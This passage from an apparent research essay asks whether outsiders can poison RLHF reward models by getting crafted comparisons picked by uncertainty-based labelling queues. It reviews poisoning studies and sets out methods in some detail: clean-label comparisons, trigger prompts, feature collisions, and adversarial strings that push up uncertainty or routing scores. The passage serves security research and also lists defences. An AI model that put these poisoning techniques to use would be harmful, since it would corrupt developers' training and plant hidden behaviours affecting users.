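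Filters for privacy and safety come earlier. OpenAI removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information, and Meta screens its traffic for the same kind of information and for unsafe content. These filters would catch a trigger that looked like a phone number or an openly abusive prompt, but they aren't designed to find a harmless word an attacker has chosen as a trigger.

General anomaly detection may not help much either. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned reward models that score images and tried six statistical detectors on the poisoned comparisons. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean comparisons, each detector caught less than 7% of the poisoned ones. With the threshold set to flag 5%, the best detector caught 24%.

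Consent settings protect users' privacy but don't keep out attackers, who will agree to the use of their data. These settings can also raise the attackers' share of the data. If attackers write 1% of prompts and half of the other users opt out, the attackers' share of the remaining prompts rises to about 2%.

### A production queue that selects by uncertainty

OpenAI has chosen user traffic for labelling partly by uncertainty, but for a moderation classifier rather than a reward model. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this classifier, which detects text containing hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm or harassment.

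Markov and colleagues took a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and had the current classifier score each text. Three procedures then picked texts for labelling in parallel: one at random, one from texts with high scores for a forbidden category, and one from texts with scores closest to 0.5. They regard active learning as a necessity because some categories are so rare. Only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so labelling 10,000 at random would have found about four examples. Active learning found up to 22 times as many undesired texts as random sampling, and an attacker would want the same enrichment for poisoned material.

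This system closely resembles the filter for offensive advertisements that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues imagined, and here too an outsider writes the whole item.

Some features of OpenAI's process would have made an attack harder. The final step reweighted the selected texts by the square root of the number that shared certain metadata. Markov and colleagues don't name the metadata, but if it identified the customer, a customer who sent 100 times as much text would get only ten times the weight. To find wrong labels, the company also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and flagged texts in the other half where the model disagreed with the label. Auditors examined a sample of the flagged texts, but the auditors would have passed clean-label poison.

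The moderation queue shows that OpenAI has used uncertainty to select outsiders' text for labeling, but not that it did so for a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues don't mention uncertainty-based selection when they describe how they built their dataset. Nie and colleagues track prompt difficulty, measured by reward scores, when they sample conversations, but they do this to keep the mix of difficulty steady.

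### Why a pattern in the prompt is not enough

An attacker who plants a trigger in pictures of birds teaches the classifier to link the trigger directly to the label "bird". A trigger in a prompt can't work this way, because both responses in a comparison share the same prompt.

To see why, split the reward for response y to prompt x into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here a depends only on the prompt, b only on the response, and c on how the two fit together. The reward gap between responses A and B is then

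r(x, A) − r(x, B) = b(A) − b(B) + c(x, A) − c(x, B)

The prompt-only term a(x) has cancelled out, so training puts no pressure on it, whatever label the annotator gives. A word in the prompt therefore can't earn a higher or lower reward on its own. For the same reason, Ouyang and colleagues could shift all the scores to a convenient average before training the policy. The cancellation also means that reward scores for different prompts aren't comparable, as Nie and colleagues found. A low score may reflect the length of a conversation rather than a bad response.

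Meta also trains a second reward model that reads both responses together and predicts which is better. There, a term that depends only on the prompt could favour whichever response comes first. But the developers put the better response in a random position, so this term would be right only half the time.

A trigger in the prompt therefore has to work through c, the part of the reward that depends on the prompt and response together. Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to recommend a certain brand of software whenever someone asks about taxes. Let T be 1 if the prompt is about taxes and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the response names the brand and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the reward model to learn a positive weight w in the term

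c(x, y) = w × T(x) × F(y)

A label changes w in proportion to

(1 − p) × T × (F of the preferred response − F of the rejected response)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The result depends on where the brand name appears:

| Prompt about taxes? | Which response names the brand? | Effect on w |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either, both or neither | None |
| Yes | Both or neither | None |
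| Yes | Only the preferred one | Rises |
| Yes | Only the rejected one | Falls |

A real reward model is a neural network with no separate weight for brand names in tax advice, so what it learns from one comparison can affect its scores on other subjects. Any part of the score that is the same for both responses still cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

### What makes a comparison clean-label

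A clean-label comparison has the planted feature in only one of its two responses, and honest judges would prefer that response even without the feature. In the tax example, one response might give the right filing deadline and name the brand, while the other gives the wrong deadline and doesn't name it. Judges choose the correct answer, but the reward model is trained only on their choice, not their reasons, so it may attribute part of the preference to the brand name. An attacker who wants to lower the reward for a feature puts it in the response that judges would reject.

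The feature must not affect which response the judges prefer. If the brand name reads like an advertisement, some judges may prefer the response without it. This constraint is tighter for text than for images. Duan and colleagues hid their feature in small pixel changes that a neural network picked up but people hardly noticed. Judges can read every word of a response, so a planted phrase has to be one they don't mind.

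Meta's developers look for this kind of correlation. They discard pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, and they track whether particular phrases occur more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones. These checks should catch a feature that appears throughout the dataset, but a brand name in a few dozen comparisons about taxes would be harder to notice in the overall figures.

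### From writing the prompt to writing everything

Suppose first that an outsider asks ordinary questions about taxes and leaves the rest to the policy, which names the brand in 2% of its responses. If the two responses are independent, exactly one of them names the brand in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of comparisons, which is 39 out of 1,000. If the brand name is unrelated to response quality, it will be in the better response in about 20 of those and in the worse one in the other 19. The labels then push w up about as often as down, so the outsider has almost no net effect on it.

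The outsider could do better by asking questions for which the brand is the right answer. Honest judges would prefer the response that names it, so the comparison would be clean-label even though the outsider wrote only the prompt. But the reward model might learn, correctly, only that naming the brand is good when someone asks about it. The attack works only if this preference spreads to questions where the brand is irrelevant, and none of the studies described here tested whether it would.

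A prompt can also influence the responses directly. Asking the policy to mention the brand doesn't help if both responses then mention it, because the feature cancels out of the comparison. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used prompts that avoid this by leading a model to choose at random between two answers, one of which contained the planted content. GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 43% of samples, so two independent samples would differ in 49% of cases (2 × 0.43 × 0.57). Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gave it in 47%, so two samples would differ in 50% of cases. An outsider who writes only the prompt can therefore get the feature into exactly one response about half the time.

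Honest labels would still defeat the attack. If the model chooses at random which response contains the planted content, that content is no more likely to appear in the better response than in the worse one. In Hillel and colleagues' main experiments, the planted content was also false or insecure, so honest annotators would usually have rejected it and taught the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attackers instead voted for the planted response themselves. They also poisoned the policy's training directly, without a reward model or a selector.

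To use honest labels, an outsider would need a prompt that makes the planted feature appear mostly in the better response. This might be possible when the two responses come from different models, and Nie and colleagues draw some of their alternative responses from a pool of models. If a stronger model follows an awkward request that a weaker one misses, the requested feature will mostly appear in the better response. But the request is visible to annotators and included in the reward model's input, so the reward model would most naturally learn to reward following requests. No one has tested whether it would also reward the feature when nobody asks for it.

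An outsider who writes both responses avoids these difficulties. The attacker in Duan and colleagues' experiments contributes pairs of images to a crowdsourcing project and can't influence the labels. For each prompt, the attacker makes a good image and a clearly worse one, then uses the collision method of *Poison Frogs!* to make the reward model's image encoder confuse the good one with an image of something else, such as a strawberry. In a blind test of 120 pairs, with three annotators for each, people preferred the altered image in 92% of them. The attacker must know the encoder's parameters, which is realistic when developers build on a public encoder.

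These pairs meet the definition of a clean-label comparison, but uncertainty sampling may pass over them because they are easy to judge. Duan and colleagues deliberately made one image in each pair much better than the other. A competent reward model would probably score that image much higher too, and a selector that picks near-ties would then leave the pair in the pool. Their experiments did not include such a selector.

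### Poisoning through prompts alone

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of poisoning by ordinary chatbot users. Its attackers submit prompts that contain a trigger, such as a politician's name, and hope that the developer will use them in training. They want the chatbot to write toxic responses whenever the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. They can't edit responses or labels, and they know nothing about the reward model.

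Chen and colleagues poisoned the prompts used to train the policy, after the reward model was finished. An uncertainty-based attack needs to enter at an earlier stage. They took rewards from existing classifiers for hate speech, toxic comments or positive sentiment, without using human labellers or training a reward model on comparisons. They looked for prompts that led to toxic responses the classifier failed to recognise, so that training reinforced those responses. This exploited mistakes the reward model already made, whereas poisoned comparisons would create new ones.

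The attackers found such prompts in two ways. They searched existing text for prompts that drew responses with both high toxicity and high reward from GPT-2, an older public model. They also used an optimiser to write short prefixes that made a model repeat a chosen toxic sentence. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and measured the toxicity of its responses on a scale from 0 to 1:

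| Poisoned share of prompts | Search, no trigger | Search, trigger | Prefixes, no trigger | Prefixes, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

Before any of this training, the model scored 0.079 without the trigger and 0.074 with it. The trigger raised toxicity in every poisoned model, but the effect didn't grow steadily with the amount of poison. For the optimised prefixes, it was largest at 1%, the lowest rate tested. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs account for part of the result, so the headline figure, a 227% rise from 1% poisoning, is less reliable than the general finding that the trigger raises toxicity.

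Results on GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, were also mixed. In one test of the 2.7-billion-parameter model, toxicity with the trigger was 0.200 after clean training. It was higher after poisoning with the optimised prefixes, at 0.346, but slightly lower after poisoning with the searched prompts, at 0.189.

Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, based on an average of about 38 prompts per InstructGPT user. The estimate assumes that the developer trains on everything those users submit. They cite OpenAI and Anthropic policies from 2024 as evidence that both companies may train on users' data, but we can't tell from such policies how many of a user's prompts enter training or whether annotators see them. Chen and colleagues also expect commercial chatbots to refuse many of the attack prompts, so an attacker might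 have to try many to find enough that work.

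## Can an outsider raise a reward model's uncertainty?

A poisoned comparison can't affect the reward model unless the selector sends it to the annotators. None of the preference-poisoning studies discussed here tests whether an attacker can get one selected, although each covers part of the problem. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), the learner chooses its own comparisons, but the adversary can only flip the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also studies flipped labels, in a fixed dataset that the attacker can't add to. The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) writes new pairs that favour mentions of a chosen entity and puts them straight into the reward model's training data. Duan and colleagues come closest, using crafted image pairs and honest annotators, but their experiments have no selector.

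| Study | Learner chooses the comparisons | Attacker writes comparisons | Honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* | Yes | No | No |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | No | No | No |
| *Best-of-Venom* | No | Yes | No |
| Duan and colleagues, clean-label version | No | Yes | Yes |

The evidence on selection is therefore indirect, coming from attacks on other models' uncertainty estimates and from studies of how reward models score altered or unusual text.

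### Near-ties that people can judge

The attacker needs a comparison that people can decide but the reward model can't. This table gives an example of each combination, assuming the selector picks the comparisons closest to 50%.

| | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model sure | Asked for the largest planet, one response says Jupiter and the other Mars. The selector skips the pair. | Two correct explanations, one long and one short. The reward model has learned to favour length. The selector skips the pair. |
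| Reward model unsure | Two long tax calculations, one of which adds a deduction instead of subtracting it. The selector picks the pair, and annotators who notice the error choose the other response. | "The deadline is 15 April" and "The deadline is April 15". The selector picks the pair, and annotators split evenly. |

Clean-label poisoning needs comparisons like the tax calculations. The two deadlines are at least as likely to enter the queue, but they are useless to an attacker. When annotators split evenly, the labels on 100 ties typically push the reward gap by a net total of about 5, in a direction the attacker can't choose. When 90% of annotators agree, the net total is about 40, in the direction the attacker chose.

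Near-identical responses also take up places in the labelling queue, and ordinary users produce them by asking any question with one short answer. Suppose the reward gaps in a pool follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2. A developer who labels the closest 1% takes only pairs with a gap smaller than 0.025, where the predicted preference lies between 49.4% and 50.6%. For a developer who labels 10%, the limit is 0.25, and the predicted preference lies between roughly 44% and 56%. To get a pair selected, an attacker has to bring the reward gap between two responses of different quality below the developer's limit.

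Selectors that measure uncertainty in the reward model's estimates rank the two deadlines much lower. Zhao and Jun describe a comparison by features z that change sign when the two responses swap places, so z is zero if the responses are identical. The estimated gap and the width of its confidence interval are both proportional to z. If z shrinks to a tenth, the interval does too, and the comparison drops down the ranking. An ensemble also gives near-identical responses a low information gain. Both kinds of selector therefore pass over harmless, near-identical pairs that would otherwise compete with the attacker's comparisons.

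An outsider who writes only prompts could ask questions that the policy answers correctly about half the time. Two independent responses would then differ in correctness about half the time. Reward models have trouble with such pairs. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a strong public reward model that ranked only 46.6% of pairs correctly on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which the content differs subtly and the style can mislead. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, ranked 78.9% correctly, so a careful judge could usually tell which response was better. But the reward model's low accuracy doesn't prove that its score gaps were small, since it may have been confidently wrong. The attacker would also need the planted feature to appear mainly in the correct responses, which a prompt alone doesn't ensure.

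### Writing about unfamiliar subjects

Xu and colleagues built a preference model that estimates its own ignorance. It reads both responses together and calculates

predicted gap = g / u, where u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here g is the raw gap and φ is a list of features describing the comparison. The term φᵀΣφ is large if few training comparisons had similar features, and λ sets how much it counts. Dividing by u pulls the predictions for unfamiliar comparisons towards 50%. After training on one preference dataset, the model had consistently higher u on two outside benchmarks than on its training and validation data. On both benchmarks, it was less accurate on the pairs with higher u.

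Uncertainty about unfamiliar subjects or formats is probably the easiest kind for an outsider to produce, because it requires no access to the model. The outsider only has to guess which subjects or formats are rare in the developer's data. But subjects that are new to the reward model may also be new to the annotators, who then can't be relied on to agree.

The effect also wears off. If the predicted preference stays near 50%, labelling n comparisons with the same features reduces φᵀΣφ from v to

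v / (1 + nv/4)

A value of 4 falls to 2 after one label and to 0.4 after nine. The scores don't change until the developer retrains, so an attacker who repeats one unusual theme could get many comparisons into a single batch but few into later ones. The image attack of Zhi and colleagues had the same limitation.

Prompt writers could also exploit a poorly designed ensemble. Comparisons don't fix the absolute level of reward scores, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, two reward models can give the same response very different scores and still agree on every comparison. If a developer measured disagreement by the variance of the raw scores, a prompt might reach the queue only because it shifted the models' scores by different amounts. Measuring disagreement about the reward gap avoids this problem.

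### From pixels to words

An attacker can slightly adjust thousands of pixels in an image until the model's output reaches the desired value. Duan and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 out of 255, which was enough to bring an image's features close to those of a quite different image. Smaller limits worked less well. In text, the smallest change is a whole character, which readers can usually see.

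Ru, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space*, ran into this difficulty while trying to make active learning faster. They moved the internal representations of labelled sentences to the classifier's decision boundary, as an attacker would. The resulting points did not correspond to real sentences, so they searched the pool for the unlabelled sentences with the nearest representations and ranked those by entropy. An attacker could do the same with a large collection of existing text, but would need the model's representations and could get only as close to the boundary as the nearest sentence in the collection.

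Small edits can still have large effects on reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to a standard set of comparisons, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. The edits were designed to preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking of the two responses, and none required access to the model. In one case, swapping the answer formats of two solutions to a mathematical problem reduced a leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some edits pushed accuracy below 50%.

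Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models of their own, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows how often each model ranked the better response higher.

| Type of comparison | Standard model, original text | Standard model, edited text | Paraphrase-trained model, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
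| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

An accuracy of 54% could come from many near-ties or from a mixture of confident right and wrong predictions. These results show that an outsider can disturb a reward model's scores without seeing them, but not that the outsider can bring two scores close together.

Most of the edits also changed the responses, which a chatbot user doesn't write. A few changed only the prompt, for example by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. For these, the test kept the original responses, whereas a real policy would respond to the altered prompt and might answer quite differently.

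One of the edits, which readers can't see, replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "e". Developers can counter this by converting look-alikes to ordinary letters and deleting zero-width characters before they score the text. Standard Unicode normalisation doesn't do all of this. For example, it leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, so developers also need a table of look-alikes.

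### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

Researchers have attacked the uncertainty estimates of classifiers directly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines an underconfidence attack as a search for a small change δ to an input x that maximises

U(x + δ), with the size of δ limited to ε

where U is the model's uncertainty estimate. The aim there is to make people disregard the model's output. In active learning, the same change would push an item up the ranking.

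Most of this work targets estimates of ambiguity. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), all earlier attacks relied on ambiguity estimates from a single model, except for one in the same group's previous paper, which considered estimates of ignorance. Less is therefore known about attacks on the selectors that work best for preference comparisons, which use estimates of ignorance.

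*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that small changes to the input, and prompts like those used to get around safety training, substantially distort the confidence that language models state in words. A reward model doesn't state its confidence, and the selector uses its numerical scores, so this result may not carry over.

In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), the attackers planted a trigger that made a language model much less certain about multiple-choice questions without changing its answer. A trigger like this would be very useful to a poisoner, because it would get comparisons selected without changing the responses. But an outsider can't plant it as the attackers did, by fine-tuning the model with a loss that pulled its predictions towards equal probabilities whenever the trigger appeared.

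The nearest equivalent with text and a selection rule is an attack on routers, which send easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one. A router scores each question's complexity and compares the score with a threshold. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) put a short string of tokens in front of a question to raise this score. The string starts as a row of exclamation marks. At each step the attacker picks a position at random, tries different tokens there and keeps the one that gives the highest score. One string can work for any question. Simply telling the router to treat the question as complex had little effect.

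Strings built on one router also worked on others the attacker had never queried, including commercial ones, but the image attack of Zhi and colleagues did no better than chance on unfamiliar models. A possible reason is that a router's score has to pass a threshold in only one direction, so the attacker can overshoot to allow for differences between routers. Overshooting doesn't work when comparisons are selected for closeness to 50%, because too large a change creates a clear preference the other way. Scores for disagreement or unfamiliarity have no such upper limit, so attacks on them may transfer better. No one has tested this on reward models.

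A filter or an annotator would easily notice a string of random-looking tokens. But Shafran and colleagues got past filters for improbable text by making the search favour more natural strings. As a defence, they suggest looking for users whose questions go to the expensive model unusually often. A developer could likewise count how often each user's prompts enter the labelling queue.

### Responses that divide reward models

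Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the best evidence that someone can manufacture disagreement between reward models. They wanted to find weaknesses in reward models and fix them. They trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and a second one scored poorly. As long as the target's score was above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, a response earned

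target's score − λ × second model's score

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it earned much less.

The attack relied heavily on the large weight on the second model's score. In a test with simulated preferences, the attack counted as successful only if the target scored a response above average and a third model, standing in for human judgement, scored it far below average. It succeeded 93% of the time with the large weight and 16% with equal weights. Two reward models can disagree strongly about a response that both rate as good, so disagreement alone doesn't lead to responses that people would reject.

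Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading public reward models. Human annotators compared the crafted responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which method produced each response. The table shows how often the reward model and the annotators disagreed in the way the attacker intended. The word-swapping method replaces words with synonyms.

| Target reward model | Crafted responses | Word swapping | Weakness found |
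|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

People agree on these pairs but the two reward models disagree, so a selector that used both models as an ensemble would rank the pairs highly. A selector that uses a single model and looks for near-ties would also rank some of them highly. In the simulated test, the target model gave crafted and ordinary responses similar scores overall, so a pair with one of each would often be close to a tie.

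But an honest label on such a pair improves the reward model by teaching it to reject gibberish, which is why Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the training data. The resulting reward models supported two to three times as many steps of policy training before quality began to fall. To do harm, an attacker would have to add something else, such as a competitor's name in every piece of gibberish, and hope that the reward model learned to penalise the name too. Bukharin and colleagues had no reason to test this.

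The method also needs access that an outsider lacks. The attacking model received scores from both reward models for every response it wrote during training, which took about 190 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. It wrote the responses itself, while a chatbot user has to get the policy to write them. The attacks transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models. After the developers retrained a reward model on the crafted responses in two rounds, the same procedure no longer found any weaknesses.

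### What an outsider can find out

A chatbot user never sees reward scores, so they can't tune prompts by querying the selector the way the black-box attacker on image classifiers did. They can infer general preferences from the policy's responses, such as a preference for lists or caveats, but can't tell whether the reward model would score two responses within 0.025 of each other. Retraining between rounds soon makes those inferences outdated.

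Developers who publish their policy's weights reveal more about their reward model. If training had fully maximised the objective, the reward gap between two responses would equal the difference in their implicit rewards, which depend only on the policy, its reference model and a constant factor τ. An outsider with both models could calculate this difference for any two responses, up to the factor τ. The estimate would be rough because real training stops short of the maximum. It would also describe the reward model used to train the published policy, which may differ from the one now choosing comparisons.

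An outsider could also use a public reward model as a substitute. How much this helps depends on how well the two models agree, and a simple calculation shows the relationship. Assume again that gaps in the pool follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the attacker submits pairs which the substitute scores as exact ties. Assume too that the errors in the substitute's estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero. For a narrow selection band,

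enrichment factor ≈ standard deviation of gaps in the pool / standard deviation of the substitute's errors

If the standard deviation is 2 in the pool and 0.5 for the errors, poisoned pairs enter the queue at four times the ordinary rate. If the two standard deviations are equal, poisoned pairs enter at the ordinary rate and the attacker gains nothing, as in the failed transfer between image classifiers.

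Developers often start their reward models from public language models, which should make the errors smaller. Bukharin and colleagues tested transfer between reward models built from different language models, so those tests don't show how well attacks transfer between reward models with the same starting point. In their simulated test, however, the two reward models had the same starting point and were trained on the same data in a different order, and the attacking model still found responses on which they disagreed sharply. Similar models can therefore differ greatly on unusual text, the kind an attacker would submit.

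### Collisions in frozen features

An outsider has the best chance of raising a reward model's uncertainty when the developer takes a public language model, freezes it and trains only a final layer on its features. Zhao and Jun tested their selection rule in this setup. Because the language model is public and frozen, an attacker can calculate the features of any response exactly. If the final layer has weights w, the reward gap between two responses is w·z, where z is the difference between their features.

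If the attacker finds a good response and a bad one with identical features, their feature difference z is zero. The reward gap is then zero whatever the weights are, so selection by closeness always picks the pair. People would agree on which response is better, but the label changes the weights in proportion to z, so the developer pays for a label that has no effect on the reward model.

To make a reward model uncertain about a pair, an attacker must match the two responses in every feature except the planted one. Suppose a reward model has one feature for thoroughness, with a weight of 2, and another for naming a certain brand, with a weight of 0. Both responses are equally thorough, and only the factually correct one names the brand. If the features don't capture factual correctness, the difference in reward is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1, or zero. When annotators choose the correct response, training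 on their label raises the brand's weight. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, as long as the brand's weight starts at zero. If few labelled comparisons involve the brand, Zhao and Jun's rule would also rank this pair highly. Each label increases the difference in reward for the next such pair, so the attack would slow down as the brand's weight rises.

This example is theoretical. A real attacker would have the same problem as Ru and colleagues in finding text to match a chosen set of features, and would also have to write both responses. A close match is easier with images, and results from Duan and colleagues hint that collisions help with selection there. They measured the gap by which a reward model trained on clean data favoured the image that annotators preferred. A random poisoned pair had a smaller gap than a random clean pair about 67% of the time, probably because the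 collision had moved the better image's features towards something the prompt didn't ask for. Few poisoned pairs had strongly negative gaps, so more of them may have been near zero, but the results don't include that figure.

A collision is unlikely to survive if the developer fine-tunes the whole language model. This is an inference from other experiments, because no one has tested it with preference comparisons. In the collision attack on image and audio classifiers, the effects disappeared once the owner also trained the feature extractor. Ru and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed sentence representations so much that they had to recalculate every one. They also found that freezing the language model considerably reduced the final accuracy, which gives developers a reason to fine-tune apart from security.

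Light fine-tuning might leave part of a collision in place. The approximate match could be enough to get a comparison selected if the developer labels 10% of the pool, but not if the developer labels 1%. The attacker's best chance would be the first batch, while the reward model is still close to the public one. An outsider misses that chance if the developer has already trained the reward model on thousands of private comparisons before taking outside submissions.

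## How labellers judge the comparisons they are sent

A poisoned comparison helps the attacker only if honest labellers give it the label the attacker expected. An experiment with paid crowd workers suggests that they nearly always will for pictures. For pairs of written responses, two careful annotators disagree about a quarter of the time even on ordinary comparisons, and the ones a selector picks may be harder to judge.

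### Crowd workers and triggered pictures

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ran the experiment in June 2020 with the images they had built to plant a backdoor. They connected their own classifier to Amazon's SageMaker, which sent the images to workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They prepared two sets of 500 photographs, one for the grey-box trigger and one for the black-box trigger. Each set had 100 from each of five classes: motor homes, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls. The first three classes were the attacker's targets, and 35 of the 100 photographs in each carried the trigger.

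Workers saw one photograph at a time and chose one of the five names or "unsure". Three workers labelled each photograph, and all 3,000 labels arrived within an hour. Triggered photographs received the attacker's label 98.1% of the time (206 of 210), and clean ones received the correct label 99.1% of the time. The other four triggered photographs were all crayfish and were labelled "unsure".

The instructions didn't warn workers about tampering, because SageMaker's own guidelines don't mention it. The test was realistic in that respect, but the task was among the easiest kinds of labelling. A Rottweiler under a faint pattern still looks like a Rottweiler, and telling it from a motor home isn't a matter of opinion. Someone comparing two answers to a tax question has to read both, notice any mistakes, and decide whether a short correct answer is better than a thorough one with a small error,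 so two honest labellers can choose differently.

### How often people agree

Two labellers choosing at random between a pair of responses would agree half the time. OpenAI's contractors on the 2022 InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose labels OpenAI didn't train on, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

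Labels are more predictable than these agreement rates suggest. If each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% then corresponds to a p of 0.84, and 63% to a p of 0.76. This calculation assumes every comparison is equally hard, so it gives only a rough average.

More recent figures vary with the task. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These counts leave out pairs on which everyone gave a tie or only a slight preference. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive,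 and any two of them agreed 56% of the time. Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three experts judged each pair of answers to questions about images, and revised instructions raised the rate of non-disagreement from 63% to 75%.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement for its dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia. Its weighted kappa is 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues' two datasets, with all the judgements left in, had values of 0.27 and 0.39. Wang and colleagues recruited better-qualified annotators, but they also collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three closest to one another, and discarded the comparison if even those three were far apart. Their figure therefore describes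 only the comparisons that survived this filtering, and annotators would disagree more often on new ones.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read through samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators had split. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
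| Unclear request, so each response answered a different reading of it | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that some annotators missed or didn't mind | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

The percentages come from small samples, but they suggest which prompts would suit an attacker. Requests for poems and ambiguous prompts are poor choices. A factual question where one of the two answers is wrong is better, if labellers can find the error.

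Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, express the effect of the prompt as a change to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(true reward gap / noise of the prompt)

When the true gap between two responses is 2, 88% of people prefer the better response if the noise is 1, and 73% do if the noise is 2. An outsider who writes only the prompt can therefore still partly control how reliably people judge the responses. The noise is hard to estimate because most prompts in preference datasets have only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that their fitted values may reflect the model's mistakes as well as people's disagreements.

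### Whether uncertain comparisons divide people

When a well-calibrated reward model scores two responses almost equally, it picks the better one about half the time. Anthropic's researchers found that, on held-out comparisons, the accuracy of a model trained only on helpfulness data closely followed the sigmoid curve. *ReFigBench* (2026) shows the same pattern for an AI judge that scored attempts to redraw scientific figures as PowerPoint slides. Where people had a clear favourite, the judge agreed with them 72.4% of the time overall, but only 58.2% of the time when its two scores were 2 to 5 points apart and 46.7% when they were less than 2 apart. The 46.7% figure is based on 306 judgements and is consistent with chance.

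These results compare the model's predictions with people's choices, but they don't show whether people agree with one another, which is what the attacker needs. The model would be right on half of the near-ties if people split evenly on each one, but also if people all agreed and the model's predictions were random.

Studies that measured human disagreement directly suggest that model uncertainty partly tracks it. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) used image datasets with several annotators per picture and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and people's disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with people on text classification tasks. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that people also disagreed about, so a selector based on disagreement between models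 would pick many ambiguous items.

Reward models may be less sensitive to ambiguity than people are. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models predicted about as large a gap between two responses when people disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. Even on MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a leading public reward model gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% on pairs with a clear human favourite. Many ambiguous comparisons would therefore not look like near-ties to the reward model, which leaves more room in the queue for comparisons that people can decide.

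Uncertain items seem to be harder to label. In *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of easily confused animals, people took almost a second longer to label images picked by uncertainty sampling than randomly chosen ones. Nobody has yet measured how often people agree on preference comparisons that a reward model picked for its own uncertainty. From the evidence, I would expect agreement to fall moderately but stay well above chance.

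### What a majority of three adds

Developers can collect several labels for each comparison and keep the majority. If each of three workers gives the needed label with probability p, all three give it with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these make

chance that the majority gives the needed label = p²(3 − 2p)

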